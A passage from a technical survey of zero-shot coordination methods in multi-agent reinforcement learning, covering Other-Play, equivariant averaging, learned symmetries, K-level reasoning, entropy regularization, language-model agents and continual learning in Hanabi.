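Here $D_k$ is designer $k$'s copy, $\boldsymbol{\pi}_k$ is the team trained on it, and $f_k$ translates that team's policies back into the original task. The new numbering can also swap the two players, so Treutlein and colleagues extend Other-Play to symmetries between players.

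#### Several best policies

Hu and colleagues implicitly assumed that the Other-Play objective has only one best policy. Treutlein and colleagues disprove this with a two-round game with two levers. In each round, the players get a reward of 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 otherwise. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

In the first round they can only guess, so they match half the time. If they miss, they have to guess again, because nothing tells them whose lever to use. If they match, they can both repeat their choice, or both switch to the other lever. Either plan guarantees a match in the second round and has an expected total of 0.5, the best possible under Other-Play. If one player repeats and the other switches, though, they are certain to miss after a match:

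| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| Player repeats | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Player switches | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If separate training runs are equally likely to produce either plan, agents from different runs score 0 on average when paired. Relabelling the levers can't raise this average, because both plans treat the two levers alike.

Adding a third lever removes the problem. In the three-lever version described in *Expected Return Symmetries*, players who miss in the first round can both switch to the lever neither has pulled. If they match, repeating is the only safe plan, because switching would leave two levers to choose from. The players match a third of the time in the first round and always in the second. So Other-Play works when the task's structure points to a single answer, but not when it leaves two equally good ones.

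Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the gap in Hanabi may have the same cause. If so, longer or better training would not close it, because agents with incompatible policies may each have found a perfect solution to the Other-Play objective.

#### Tie-breaking

Their remedy is to train several policies with Other-Play, score each one and keep the policy with the highest score. Every designer must compute the same score for equivalent policies, so they first rewrite each game to make the names irrelevant: the first action to appear becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on. A neural network with random weights, generated from a shared seed, then maps each rewritten game to a number, and the policy's score is the average of these numbers.

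Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal in the label-free coordination problem. In their experiments, designers who each chose among up to 32 policies came close to the best possible cross-play score in two lever games.

But they consider this solution a reason to reject the problem they had defined. The shared seed determines whether everyone repeats or switches, so choosing one is an arbitrary agreement of the kind that zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. A tie-breaking rule with a natural justification would be easier to defend. One example is a preference for simple plans, which would favour repeating in the two-lever game.

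Some tasks have no natural rule of this kind. In another of their games, one player has an extra task in the final round, so the two players are no longer interchangeable. After a miss, the best Other-Play policies send one particular player to the other's lever, but it is equally sensible to move the player with the extra task or the one without it. If two designers choose differently, both players move or both stay, and they miss again. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have the players guess at random after a miss, but that plan scores lower under the label-free objective, so no optimal algorithm would learn it.

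Treutlein and colleagues propose a different aim, in which designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not on names, random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes an implementation and trains an agent on a randomly drawn task. Treutlein and colleagues admit that this aim is hard to formalise because the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Wolski and colleagues have since tested Other-Play across varied implementations in one benchmark, with encouraging results.

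### Building the symmetries into the network

Other-Play shows a network many relabelled games, but nothing forces the network to treat them alike. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, enforce this by averaging the network's output over a list $G$ of $|G|$ symmetries:

$$\pi_G(a \mid h) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{\phi \in G} \pi(\phi(a) \mid \phi(h))$$

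Suppose the list contains only "no change" and "swap red and blue". A network hints red with probability 0.9 when its partner has a playable red card, but hints blue with probability only 0.5 in the same situation with the colors swapped. Averaging makes both probabilities 0.7.

The list has to form a group, which means that applying any two of its symmetries in a row gives another symmetry on the list, and each symmetry can be undone by one on the list. For example, if the five colours are arranged in a circle, turning it by zero to four places gives five relabellings that form a group. If the colours are renamed by turning the circle one place, the sum has the same five terms in a different order. If the list contained only "no change" and "one place", the sum for the renamed game would include a turn of two places, and the outputs for the original and renamed games would no longer correspond.

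Averaging over all 120 rearrangements would take a lot of computation, so Muglich and colleagues used these five turns, or these plus the circle's five mirror images. They applied the average, without further training, to agents that they or other researchers had already trained. The table gives average cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi.

| Agents | As trained | Average over 5 | Average over 10 |
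|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.57 | 13.62 |
| Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.07 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning, fifth level | 23.77 | 23.77 | 23.89 |

Independent Q-learning gained the most, about three points. Off-belief learning agents gained almost nothing, but they already scored close to their self-play average of 24.20. Among Other-Play agents, the share of games in which the team lost all three lives fell from 31 to 25 per cent with the average over ten. Muglich and colleagues point out that averaging would not change a fully equivariant network. Other-Play had therefore not taught its agents to treat all colours alike, even though they had trained on all 120 rearrangements.

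Still, the average closed only about one point of the gap of more than eight. Enforcing all 120 rearrangements might close more, but the result fits Treutlein and colleagues' suspicion that much of the gap comes from policies that respect the symmetries but still don't match each other.

Muglich and colleagues also trained new agents with random relabellings from the smaller lists and applied the average afterwards. These agents scored 15.45 with five relabellings and 16.08 with ten, compared with 15.32 for the original Other-Play agents. The larger gain is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. The smaller lists did no visible harm, which is useful in tasks with too many symmetries to list.

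Averaging has drawbacks. If a network behaves very differently under each relabelling, the average can come close to random play, which is equivariant but useless. The agent also needs the list of symmetries whenever it plays, rather than only during training as with Other-Play alone, and it must compute its output once for each symmetry. But a developer can use averaging to improve an agent that somebody else has trained.

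### Who supplies the list

Symmetries are easiest to supply in advance when the developer also designs the task. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents rewarded for conforming could learn to open with the same guess before hearing from their neighbours. The researchers consider this unrealistic, so they use Other-Play. They wrote the simulation's rules, so they are in a good position to know its symmetries.

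In Hanabi, anyone can check the list of symmetries against the rulebook. For a small task with a complete written model, a program can test a proposed symmetry by comparing every transition, observation and reward. Finding all the symmetries is harder, and Treutlein and colleagues note that it is equivalent to graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the names of their points. A public road has no complete written model, so the list would depend on engineers' judgement.

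Designers whose agents must coordinate also need to use the same list of symmetries. Suppose one firm lists the nine levers as interchangeable and another lists no symmetries at all. The first firm's agent pulls the 0.9 lever, the second firm's agent pulls one of the others, and they never earn anything. Someone both firms trust, such as a standards body, would have to certify the list. But a body with that authority could often just set a convention, as traffic law does for which side of the road to drive on. A certified list is more useful where new situations arise too often for anyone to write a rule for each.

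#### Lists that are too short or too long

If the only symmetry on the list is the one that changes nothing, Other-Play is the same as self-play. An incomplete list leaves some conventions untouched, and the gaps may be hard to notice. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give an example from OvercookedV2, a simulated kitchen where two agents cook together. In the layout they tested, only one agent can see the recipe, and the other has to infer it from its partner's actions. The benchmark's creators had applied Other-Play by swapping the two ingredients, and reported an average cross-play score of 47.

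Benintendi and colleagues kept the same ingredient swap but centred each agent's view on the agent itself instead of on a fixed map, and the score rose to 116.8. With the fixed map, agents had also developed conventions tied to particular places in the kitchen, which swapping ingredients does not prevent. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, but the new view seems to have mattered more than the list of symmetries. In the newer experiment, independent PPO without Other-Play scored 104.2, and the 12.6-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 21.

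A list that is too long makes an agent prepare for partners that no sensible designer would build. A developer who wrongly listed all ten levers as interchangeable would train the agent with a partner that chooses each lever equally often. The agent could then expect a payoff of at most 0.1 and would have no reason to prefer the lever that pays 0.9. *Expected Return Symmetries* considers the extreme case, in which the list includes every possible way of turning one policy into another and the agent learns the best response to a random player.

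Even a correct list of symmetries can leave agents with no shared basis for choosing the same action. Benintendi and colleagues built a game in which two agents must privately pick the same card out of five, with both colours and positions interchangeable. Agents trained with Other-Play did no better than chance, whether paired with strangers or with their training partners. Benintendi and colleagues' method let each agent see which cards its partner's network was attending to, and strangers then picked the same card 82 per cent of the time. The method requires agents to exchange readings from their networks while they play, and a program to pick out the relevant objects during training. A self-driving car is unlikely to get such readings from another manufacturer's car and can't get them from a human driver.

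#### Why exact symmetries are rare

Most real tasks have parts that are not interchangeable. Two warehouse robots may differ in size or battery life, and two shelves are rarely the same distance from the door. Labels can also have agreed meanings, and a driver who treated red and green lights as interchangeable would ignore a convention that every other driver knows. Left and right might be symmetric on a road without traffic rules, but the law requires drivers to keep to one side of a public road, so an agent trained to treat the two sides alike could drive worse there.

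Small differences can remove a symmetry without removing the coordination problem. Suppose the nine levers pay slightly different amounts, all close to 1.0. No two are exactly interchangeable, so the correct list of symmetries is empty and Other-Play becomes self-play. If both firms know the exact amounts, they can pick the highest, but if each relies on its own slightly inaccurate measurements, they may pick different levers and earn nothing.

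*Expected Return Symmetries* constructs a task in which two players earn the same total whether both choose action 0 or both choose action 1, but what happens along the way differs. Swapping the actions is therefore not an exact symmetry of the task, so Other-Play with a supplied list of exact symmetries does not stop one pair of agents from settling on 0 and another on 1. For such cases, the paper replaces the supplied list with looser symmetries that the algorithm learns from trained agents.

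## Coordinating when no symmetries are supplied

Other-Play trains an agent with relabelled partners, and the training works the same way wherever the list of relabellings comes from. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich and colleagues learn the list from agents they have already trained. Other approaches don't use relabellings, but each needs something else in place of the list. Some change whom an agent practises with or how randomly it acts during training, while others use language models, which can read a shared description of the task.

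### Symmetries learned from trained agents

Learned symmetries can also cover parts of a task that are only nearly interchangeable. Muglich and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the cat-and-dog game in which a correct guess earns 11 points for a dog but 10 for a cat, and Alice earns 0.01 for switching the light on. "On means dog" and "on means cat" both earn about 10.5 points on average, so separate training runs can still produce opposite codes. Other-Play with exact symmetries can't prevent this, because the animals are no longer exactly interchangeable, and neither are the two states of the light.

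An expected-return symmetry is a relabelling that turns every one of the best policies into another of the best policies. It may change individual rewards and transitions, provided that the average total stays the same. The formal definition considers only joint policies in which each agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q^i(h^i, a)/\lambda)$, the same rule as in the proof for off-belief learning. Here $Q^i$ is the expected return if everyone follows the same joint policy afterwards. Let $\Pi^*_\lambda$ be the set of such policies with the highest self-play score. A relabelling $\phi$ is an expected-return symmetry if

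$$\phi(\boldsymbol{\pi}) \in \Pi^*_\lambda \quad \text{for every } \boldsymbol{\pi} \in \Pi^*_\lambda$$

The rule gives every action some probability, so the policies can reach every possible situation. Otherwise, a relabelling could arbitrarily change an agent's behaviour in situations that never arise in good play without affecting the score.

Strictly, the definition excludes the example with the light, because the extra 0.01 slightly changes the probabilities. The learning procedure only compares scores, so a change this small has no practical effect. Exact symmetries always satisfy the definition, so the learned list can in principle include every symmetry a developer would have supplied for Other-Play.

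#### The procedure in Hanabi

In two-player Hanabi, each simulated developer works alone and takes these steps:

1. Train six policies in self-play and make them choose actions by the rule above.
2. Pick two actions at random, such as "hint red" and "hint blue", and swap them.
3. Train a network to relabel the observations so that the six policies score well again despite the swap. The policies themselves stay fixed.
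4. Do this for 64 random swaps and keep the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score.
5. Train five new policies with Other-Play on those 11 relabellings, and use the one with the highest score.

In the third step, the network's parameters $\theta$ maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi} \sim P}\left[J(\phi_\theta(\boldsymbol{\pi}))\right]$$

where $P$ is the pool of six policies. The swap has to stay fixed because the network could otherwise reach a perfect score by changing nothing. Extra terms in the objective favour relabellings that undo themselves when applied twice and that still work in combination with others.

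Independent PPO without relabellings averaged 24.04 points in self-play and 4.02 in within-method cross-play. Other-Play raised the cross-play average to 8.61 with all 120 colour rearrangements and to 21.64 with the 11 learned relabellings. Self-play scores fell by only 0.3. The learned list presumably did better than the exact one because it also covers conventions that treat all the colours alike.

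This takes a lot of training. To produce one agent, a developer trains 11 policies and fits 64 relabellings. For five developers, as in the Hanabi experiment, the total is 55 policies and 320 relabellings. Self-play must already work in the task, but developers don't need to know the task's symmetries or replace hidden cards in the middle of a game.

#### Where learned symmetries help less

The results in OvercookedV2, the simulated kitchen, are much weaker. Average cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores therefore shrank mostly because agents got worse with their own partners.

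With three levers, each of Muglich and colleagues' five agents learned exactly the six rearrangements of the levers. But some incompatible policies are not relabellings of each other, such as repeating and switching in the two-lever game. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like Other-Play, fails there.

Muglich and colleagues say that the procedure's success also depends heavily on which policies it learns from. If all six happen to share a convention, the procedure has little evidence about the alternatives.

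### Training against a simpler partner

K-level reasoning comes from behavioural game theory, where it describes how people think about each other in unfamiliar games. A level-0 player acts at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. In principle, two developers who start from the same random player should build compatible agents, because nothing else determines the result.

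K-level reasoning assumes that the partner follows the simpler policy throughout the game, while off-belief learning assumes random play only in the past. In Hanabi, a level-1 agent paired with a random player learns to use the literal content of hints but has little reason to give any, because its partner will ignore them. A level-2 agent can give hints that a level-1 partner will use.

Researchers had already tried this in Hanabi without success, training one level at a time. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results by training all the levels together. In their synchronous version, a separate computer trains each level:

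1. Give every level a randomly initialised network, and keep copies of all of them on a central server.
2. Train each level $k$ with the copy of level $k-1$ that it last downloaded.
3. At regular intervals, upload the new version of level $k$ and download the latest version of level $k-1$.
4. Stop all the levels after 24 hours.

The sequential version spends 24 hours on each level before moving to the next, so five levels take five days. The table compares the two versions at level 5, using five runs of each.

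| Test of the level-5 agent | Sequential | Synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 16.97 | 22.29 |
| Within-method cross-play | 17.17 | 22.14 |
| With level 4 from the same run | 22.77 | 23.47 |
| With level 4 from another run | 17.04 | 23.16 |
| Games lost by using up all lives, level 4 from the same run | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Games lost by using up all lives, level 4 from another run | 19.8% | 0.6% |

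#### Why training one level at a time failed

The sequential level-5 agent plays well with the level-4 agent from its own run, so it did learn its task. It scores almost six points lower with a level-4 agent from another run. Cui and colleagues conclude that each level had learned the quirks of one frozen partner. For example, if that partner happens to discard its third card only when it holds a 5, the next level can treat the discard as a signal. Later levels can build on that code, which works only within one run.

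They also looked at the agents' estimates in games that ended with the loss of all three lives. In over 90 per cent of these games, the agent had given a positive value to the play that lost the game and negative values to harmless alternatives. It had not learned to judge these situations. Such losses averaged 19.8 per cent with a standard error of 18 points, so the problem was probably much worse in some pairings than in others.

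In synchronous training, the partner starts out acting almost at random and becomes more predictable. The agent above it therefore meets a wider range of situations and can infer less about the hidden cards from its partner's moves. Cui and colleagues checked the second effect with belief models. A model trained on ten successive versions of the level-1 agent had an average prediction loss of 1.70, compared with 1.58 for one trained only on the final version. An agent that can infer less from its partner's habits has more reason to rely on the literal content of hints.

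#### Adding a final responder

Cui and colleagues then trained one more agent alongside the hierarchy, as a best response to all of its levels, though it practised mostly with the top two. This agent scored 23.40 in self-play and 23.29 in cross-play. With a bot that imitates human players, it averaged 16.59 points, slightly more than the 16.00 of a fourth-level off-belief learning agent. The off-belief learning agent did better in cross-play, scoring 23.76.

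Training each level to respond to all the levels below it worked less well, averaging 21.42 in cross-play at level 5. Most of the practice partners were weak under this method, and a hint is less useful if the partner may ignore it.

K-level reasoning needs no symmetries, but developers have to agree on the level-0 player and roughly on the number of levels. Even then, a random level-0 player can leave the level-1 agent with several equally good choices. In the lever game, these are the nine levers worth 1.0. The level-1 agent picks one arbitrarily and every higher level copies it, so agents from two separate hierarchies match one time in nine.

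The cat-and-dog game causes a different problem. Level-1 Alice expects Bob to guess randomly whatever she shows him, so she ends the game for 1 point. Level-2 Bob then practises with an Alice who never shows him the animal, so he cannot learn how to respond if she does. Muglich and colleagues report that agents trained in such hierarchies end up taking the single point.

### Keeping policies random during training

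Synchronous training makes partners more random as a side effect. Forkel and colleagues do it deliberately, by raising a setting that PPO already has. The entropy of a policy at a given history is

$$\text{Ent}(\pi(\cdot \mid h)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\log \pi(a \mid h)$$

It is zero if the agent is certain to take one action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. PPO adds a bonus for entropy to stop agents from settling on a strategy too early. With an entropy coefficient $\beta$, the policy's parameters move in the direction

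$$\nabla J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \nabla \text{Ent}(\boldsymbol{\pi}(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h}_t))\right]$$

#### The theorem and its erratum

Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for $\beta$ above which this direction is zero at exactly one joint policy. Training stops changing the policy at that point. Training that follows the exact direction in infinitely small steps reaches this policy from any starting point.

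The policy must also respect every symmetry of the task, including those the developer doesn't know about. If it favoured red over blue in a task where colours are interchangeable, the same policy with red and blue swapped would be a second resting point, and the theorem allows only one.

The theorem assumes a table with a separate entry for every history and action. In an earlier version of the paper, Forkel and colleagues also claimed that training with ordinary steps and noisy estimates would almost surely reach the same policy. They found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, though they still believe it is true. The theorem therefore does not cover neural networks trained on sampled games, and the evidence for those comes from experiments.

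At a resting point, the policy has the form

$$\pi^i(a \mid h^i) \propto \exp\left(Q^i(h^i, a)/\beta\right)$$

The most likely action is the one with the highest value, even if the agent takes it only slightly more often than the others. Taking only that action after training therefore removes the noise and usually raises the score.

#### A game with three actions

Forkel and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a game in which two players choose at the same time:

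| | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player: A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Player: B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Player: C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Actions A and B are interchangeable. Ordinary self-play settles on either "A, A" or "B, B", each worth 2, but an agent that learned A paired with one that learned B scores −2. Over many runs, cross-play averages 0. The best choice with an unfamiliar partner is C, which always earns 1.

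Let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be the partner's probabilities. The values of the three actions are

$$Q_A = 2p_A - 2p_B + p_C, \qquad Q_B = -2p_A + 2p_B + p_C, \qquad Q_C = 1$$

If the partner is equally likely to pick A and B, then A and B are each worth $p_C$, which is less than 1, so C is better. At $\beta = 1.2$, the resting point has probabilities 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44 for A, B and C. Two players who choose with these probabilities earn about 0.69 on average. If both instead always take their most likely action, C, they earn 1.

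A small lean towards A can still grow into a convention. If $p_A$ exceeds $p_B$ by $d$, then A is worth $4d$ more than B, and the best-response formula makes the other player lean towards A as well. For small $d$, the new lean is about

$$\frac{2(p_A + p_B)}{\beta}\,d$$

At $\beta = 1.2$ this is $0.93d$, so the lean dies out. At $\beta = 1.0$ it is $1.08d$, so the players push each other further towards the same action. This matches the experiments, where agents still broke the symmetry at 1.0 but not at 1.2.

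Respecting a symmetry doesn't guarantee a good choice. In another of their games, the players earn 3 if both pick A or both pick B, 2 if both pick C, and nothing otherwise. With a nearly random partner, A and B each earn more on average than C. The resulting agents choose between A and B at random and earn 1.5 on average, although they would earn 2 if both picked C.

Developers also have to use a bonus that counts only the randomness of the present choice, as PPO's usual bonus does. Some algorithms reward agents for reaching situations where their future choices will be random. Suppose the players in the three-action game entered a second round, with ten meaningless actions, only if they earned 2. A bonus for future randomness would then give them a reason to agree on A or B, and raising the coefficient would make the problem worse.

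#### Scores in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues trained networks with memory using independent PPO, for 10 billion steps per run. The table compares a coefficient of 0.01 with one of 0.05 (0.08 for five players). The last two columns give cross-play scores for a network that processes public information separately and for their own version of off-belief learning (OBL).

| Players | Self-play, 0.01 | Cross-play, 0.01 | Self-play, higher | Cross-play, higher | Cross-play, higher, separate public input | Cross-play, OBL |
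|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.46 | 24.30 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 24.55 | 24.47 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 24.30 | not tested |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 23.59 | not tested |

With two players, changing the coefficient raises the cross-play score by nine points and lowers the self-play score by 0.03. The result beats every earlier specialised method, including the previous best of 24.30 from Off-Team Learning. One two-player run takes just over 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for six levels of OBL. With three players, the standard network scores slightly below OBL, and only the network with separate public input scores above it.

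The two-player lead over OBL is 0.15 points. Forkel and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.02, but their calculation treats all pairings among four agents as independent. Each agent appears in several pairings, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) still cited this work as the state of the art for coordinating with strangers in Hanabi. Scores can improve only a little, since the maximum is 25 and some decks make it impossible to reach.

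#### Other settings that matter

The score of 15.45 at a coefficient of 0.01 is uncertain, because Forkel and colleagues report another four runs with the same coefficient that averaged 22.78. The higher coefficient could therefore improve the score by nine points or by less than two.

The outcome also depends on how PPO estimates whether an action was good. PPO combines the rewards that followed the action with the critic's predictions, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls the mix, with lower values relying more on the critic. If the critic wrongly rates one colour above another, this error can push the policy towards a convention. The table gives two-player cross-play averages for four runs per combination.

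| Entropy coefficient | Mix 0.5 | Mix 0.8 | Mix 0.9 | Mix 0.95 | Mix 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.58 | 14.36 | 22.78 | 22.59 | 23.14 |
| 0.05 | 7.94 | 16.18 | 24.48 | 24.23 | 14.96 |
| 0.10 | 22.13 | 24.32 | 24.13 | 14.99 | 10.07 |

Some of these averages are very rough, with standard errors of up to 9.6 points, but the lowest scores on the left and right have different causes. Agents in the bottom right corner also score about 10 in self-play, so they are compatible but play badly. Those in the upper left score above 24 in self-play and fail only with partners they did not train with.

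The coefficient needed also depends on the network. Agents that remember only their latest observation needed much higher coefficients before separate runs became compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that such agents depend on highly specialised codes because they can't use earlier hints. Agents with a memory also worked well with agents trained at a different coefficient, as long as both coefficients were high and close together, so two developers don't need identical settings. To find a suitable coefficient, each developer can train several agents at each value and raise the value until cross-play scores match self-play scores.

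#### When the noise destroys the plan

The resting-point formula shows how much noise the cat-and-dog game can tolerate when Alice loses 3 or 8 points for showing Bob the animal. Bob can either guess or end the game and earn 1 point. At $\beta = 8$, after seeing the animal, Bob guesses right 71 per cent of the time, guesses wrong 6 per cent and ends the game 23 per cent, which earns about 6.8 points on average. That leaves Alice with 3.8 points if she loses 3 for showing him the animal, or −1.2 if she loses 8. She can always get 1 point by ending the game herself.

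| Cost of showing the animal | Coefficient at which Alice shows it | Coefficient at which codes for the light die out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | below about 17 | above about 8 |
| 8 | below about 4 | above about 8 |

With a cost of 3, any coefficient between 8 and 17 gives compatible agents that show the animal. With a cost of 8, no coefficient does. In the experiments with a cost of 3, Bob still read a private meaning into the light at a coefficient of 7.9 but not at 8.1, which fits the calculated lower limit of 8.

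Taking the most likely action after training can't fix the second case, because Alice's most likely action is already to end the game. Off-belief learning avoids the problem because it lets Alice rely on Bob to play competently.

The same problem may occur on a larger scale in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players have to track hidden cards as they move. Self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the coefficient was so high that the agents hardly learned to play. Forkel and colleagues don't identify the cause, and other settings might work better. But noise can easily break a plan that depends on several moves in a row. If a partner makes each of ten necessary moves correctly 90 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds about 35 per cent of the time.

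In Overcooked, an earlier version of the simulated kitchen, scores with strangers sometimes kept improving as the coefficient rose to 0.5. Previous work had used at most 0.1. Agents may be able to learn from such noisy partners because one mistake usually wastes time without ruining the rest of the game.

### Language models and shared descriptions

The methods so far assume that strangers have no common names for actions. But two language models given the same description share action names such as "turn on the light", and both have learned from human text what lights, cats and dogs usually mean. This could help them find a convention without practising together.

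Hayler and colleagues tested this in nine small games with text agents, which read the rules and choose one move at a time, and code agents, which write a program that can play either role. They told the agents in the prompts that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them.

#### Cat and dog between models

In this version of the game, Alice loses 5 points for showing the animal, but doing so still secures her 5 points whoever Bob is. Most pairs of different models averaged well below that. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for a cat, which worked with a copy of itself. In one game it described the choice as arbitrary, but called its code the usual one and used it. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "light on" as a natural warning of a dog.

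Several other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. When paired with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points and scored zero or less in 53 per cent of games, while GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played as intended. As Alice they showed the animal, and as Bob they ended the game if they saw only the light.

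The main tests used models from late 2025, and results from newer models are mixed. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini choose it less often. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy also made things worse. GPT-5.2 then showed the animal in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent, and turned on the light in the rest. It behaved as if its copy would know what the light meant, even though it used the same signal for both animals.

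#### Renaming and translating the actions

Changing the game's wording changed how the models played, which suggests that they did not reason only from the rewards. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models showed the animal more often and the two smaller models less often. When the researchers translated the whole description into German, Qwen3-14B, playing Alice, ended the game more often.

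Code agents often paired animals and signals by alphabetical order. This fails when two developers order things differently. Some agents matched "cat" with "on", but others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off". The order of the animals can also change with the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Shared names do help when everyone uses them the same way. In one version of Foerster and colleagues' small signalling game, two codes each earn 10 points and a safe choice earns 8. Code agents from different developers almost always matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2, and earned close to 10. Other-Play would have to make the safe choice and earn 8.

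In the original version of that game, only the opposite code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, always earns 10. Some code agents found it and others kept to alphabetical order, so the agents coordinated worse even though the game has a single best answer. The same conflict arises when one lever pays 1.01 and another pays slightly less but has a big red arrow next to it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one that paid more.

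#### Shared written principles

Since developers may agree on a general method in advance, Hayler and colleagues tried giving every agent the same short text about coordination. Their first version is an instruction to avoid a signalling convention if a different one would work equally well, and to avoid assigning roles that the players could just as well swap. It isn't specific to any game, so developers can agree on it before they know the task.

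With this text in the prompt, different models consistently showed the animal in the cat-and-dog game and earned 5. When two copies of the same model were tested together, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of nine games, and GPT-5.2 in five. Code agents benefited mainly in the cat-and-dog and red-arrow games.

The text can also rule out conventions that the agents need. In a ten-round version of the cat-and-dog game, players can pay to reveal the answer in early rounds and use the outcomes to agree on a code for later rounds. Without the text, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both models paid to reveal the answer in every round and scored exactly 50.

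Another game requires two players to cross a fragile bridge, which collapses if both stay on it too long. One has to go first, but the text discourages choosing which one, so two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast often waited for each other. Their failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent, but their average score improved from about −150 to −16 because the penalty for waiting is far smaller than the penalty for a collapse.

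Hayler and colleagues also had a language model write and revise such principles, keeping those that led to better scores in the cat-and-dog and bridge games. The resulting text is about two thirds shorter than the hand-written version. Its instructions are to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It worked better than the hand-written version for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent. For code agents, it produced modest gains when the paired programs came from different models, but none when the same model had written both programs separately.

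## Pretrained partners, one at a time or all at once

A developer can let an agent practise with partners that already follow different conventions, instead of trying to prevent conventions. This agent, the learner, has to find out how each partner plays. In the list by Nekoei and colleagues, the code P means that the partners are available one after another, and UP means that they are all available at the same time.

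### Lifelong Hanabi

Nekoei and colleagues built a test for the sequential case, called Lifelong Hanabi:

1. Train a pool of more than 100 agents in self-play. The main set has 100 agents, from ten training methods, five network designs and two random seeds.
2. Pair all the agents with each other, for 5,000 games per pair, to find out which ones are compatible.
3. Choose one agent as the learner and five others as its partners. The partners' networks stay fixed.
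4. Train the learner with the first partner, then the second, and so on, for up to 200 million training steps each.
5. At regular intervals, test the learner with all five partners, including those it has finished with and those it has not yet trained with.
6. After the fifth partner, test it with other agents from the pool.

In the hard version, the learner is an independent Q-learning agent that initially scores poorly with its partners. The partners also score poorly with each other, so no single convention works with all of them.

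Let $a_{i,j}$ be the learner's score with partner $j$ after it has finished training with partner $i$, divided by 25 so that it lies between 0 and 1. After $t$ partners, the average score $A_t$ and the forgetting $F_t$ are

$$A_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} a_{t,j}, \qquad F_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\left(\max_{l<t} a_{l,j} - a_{t,j}\right)$$

Forgetting is the average drop from the learner's best earlier score with each past partner. Here is an invented example with three partners:

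| After training with | Score with partner 1 | Score with partner 2 | Score with partner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Partner 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Partner 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The final average is $(0.3 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 \approx 0.57$. The score with partner 1 has dropped by 0.5 and the score with partner 2 by 0.2, so forgetting is 0.35.

The entries above the diagonal are scores with partners the learner has not yet trained with. These scores rose when the learner began training with a new partner, then fell as training went on. Nekoei and colleagues suggest that the learner first picks up useful skills and later adapts too closely to its current partner.

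### Why new partners overwrite old ones

A network uses the same weights for every partner. Suppose partner 1 hints the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and partner 2 uses the same hint to mean "play your second card". While the learner trains with partner 2, every such hint raises its estimate of the value of playing the second card. It isn't playing games with partner 1 that would correct this estimate, so it loses the response it learned with partner 1. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

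Nekoei and colleagues tested three common remedies. One of them, experience replay, stores samples of the games with each past partner. Each update then uses one batch from the current partner and a batch of the same size drawn from all past partners together.

Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) uses the stored samples only as a check. Let $g$ be the gradient for the current partner, which determines how the update changes the weights, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for the stored samples. If the two conflict, meaning that $g^\top g_{\text{ref}} < 0$, the algorithm removes the conflicting part:

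$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

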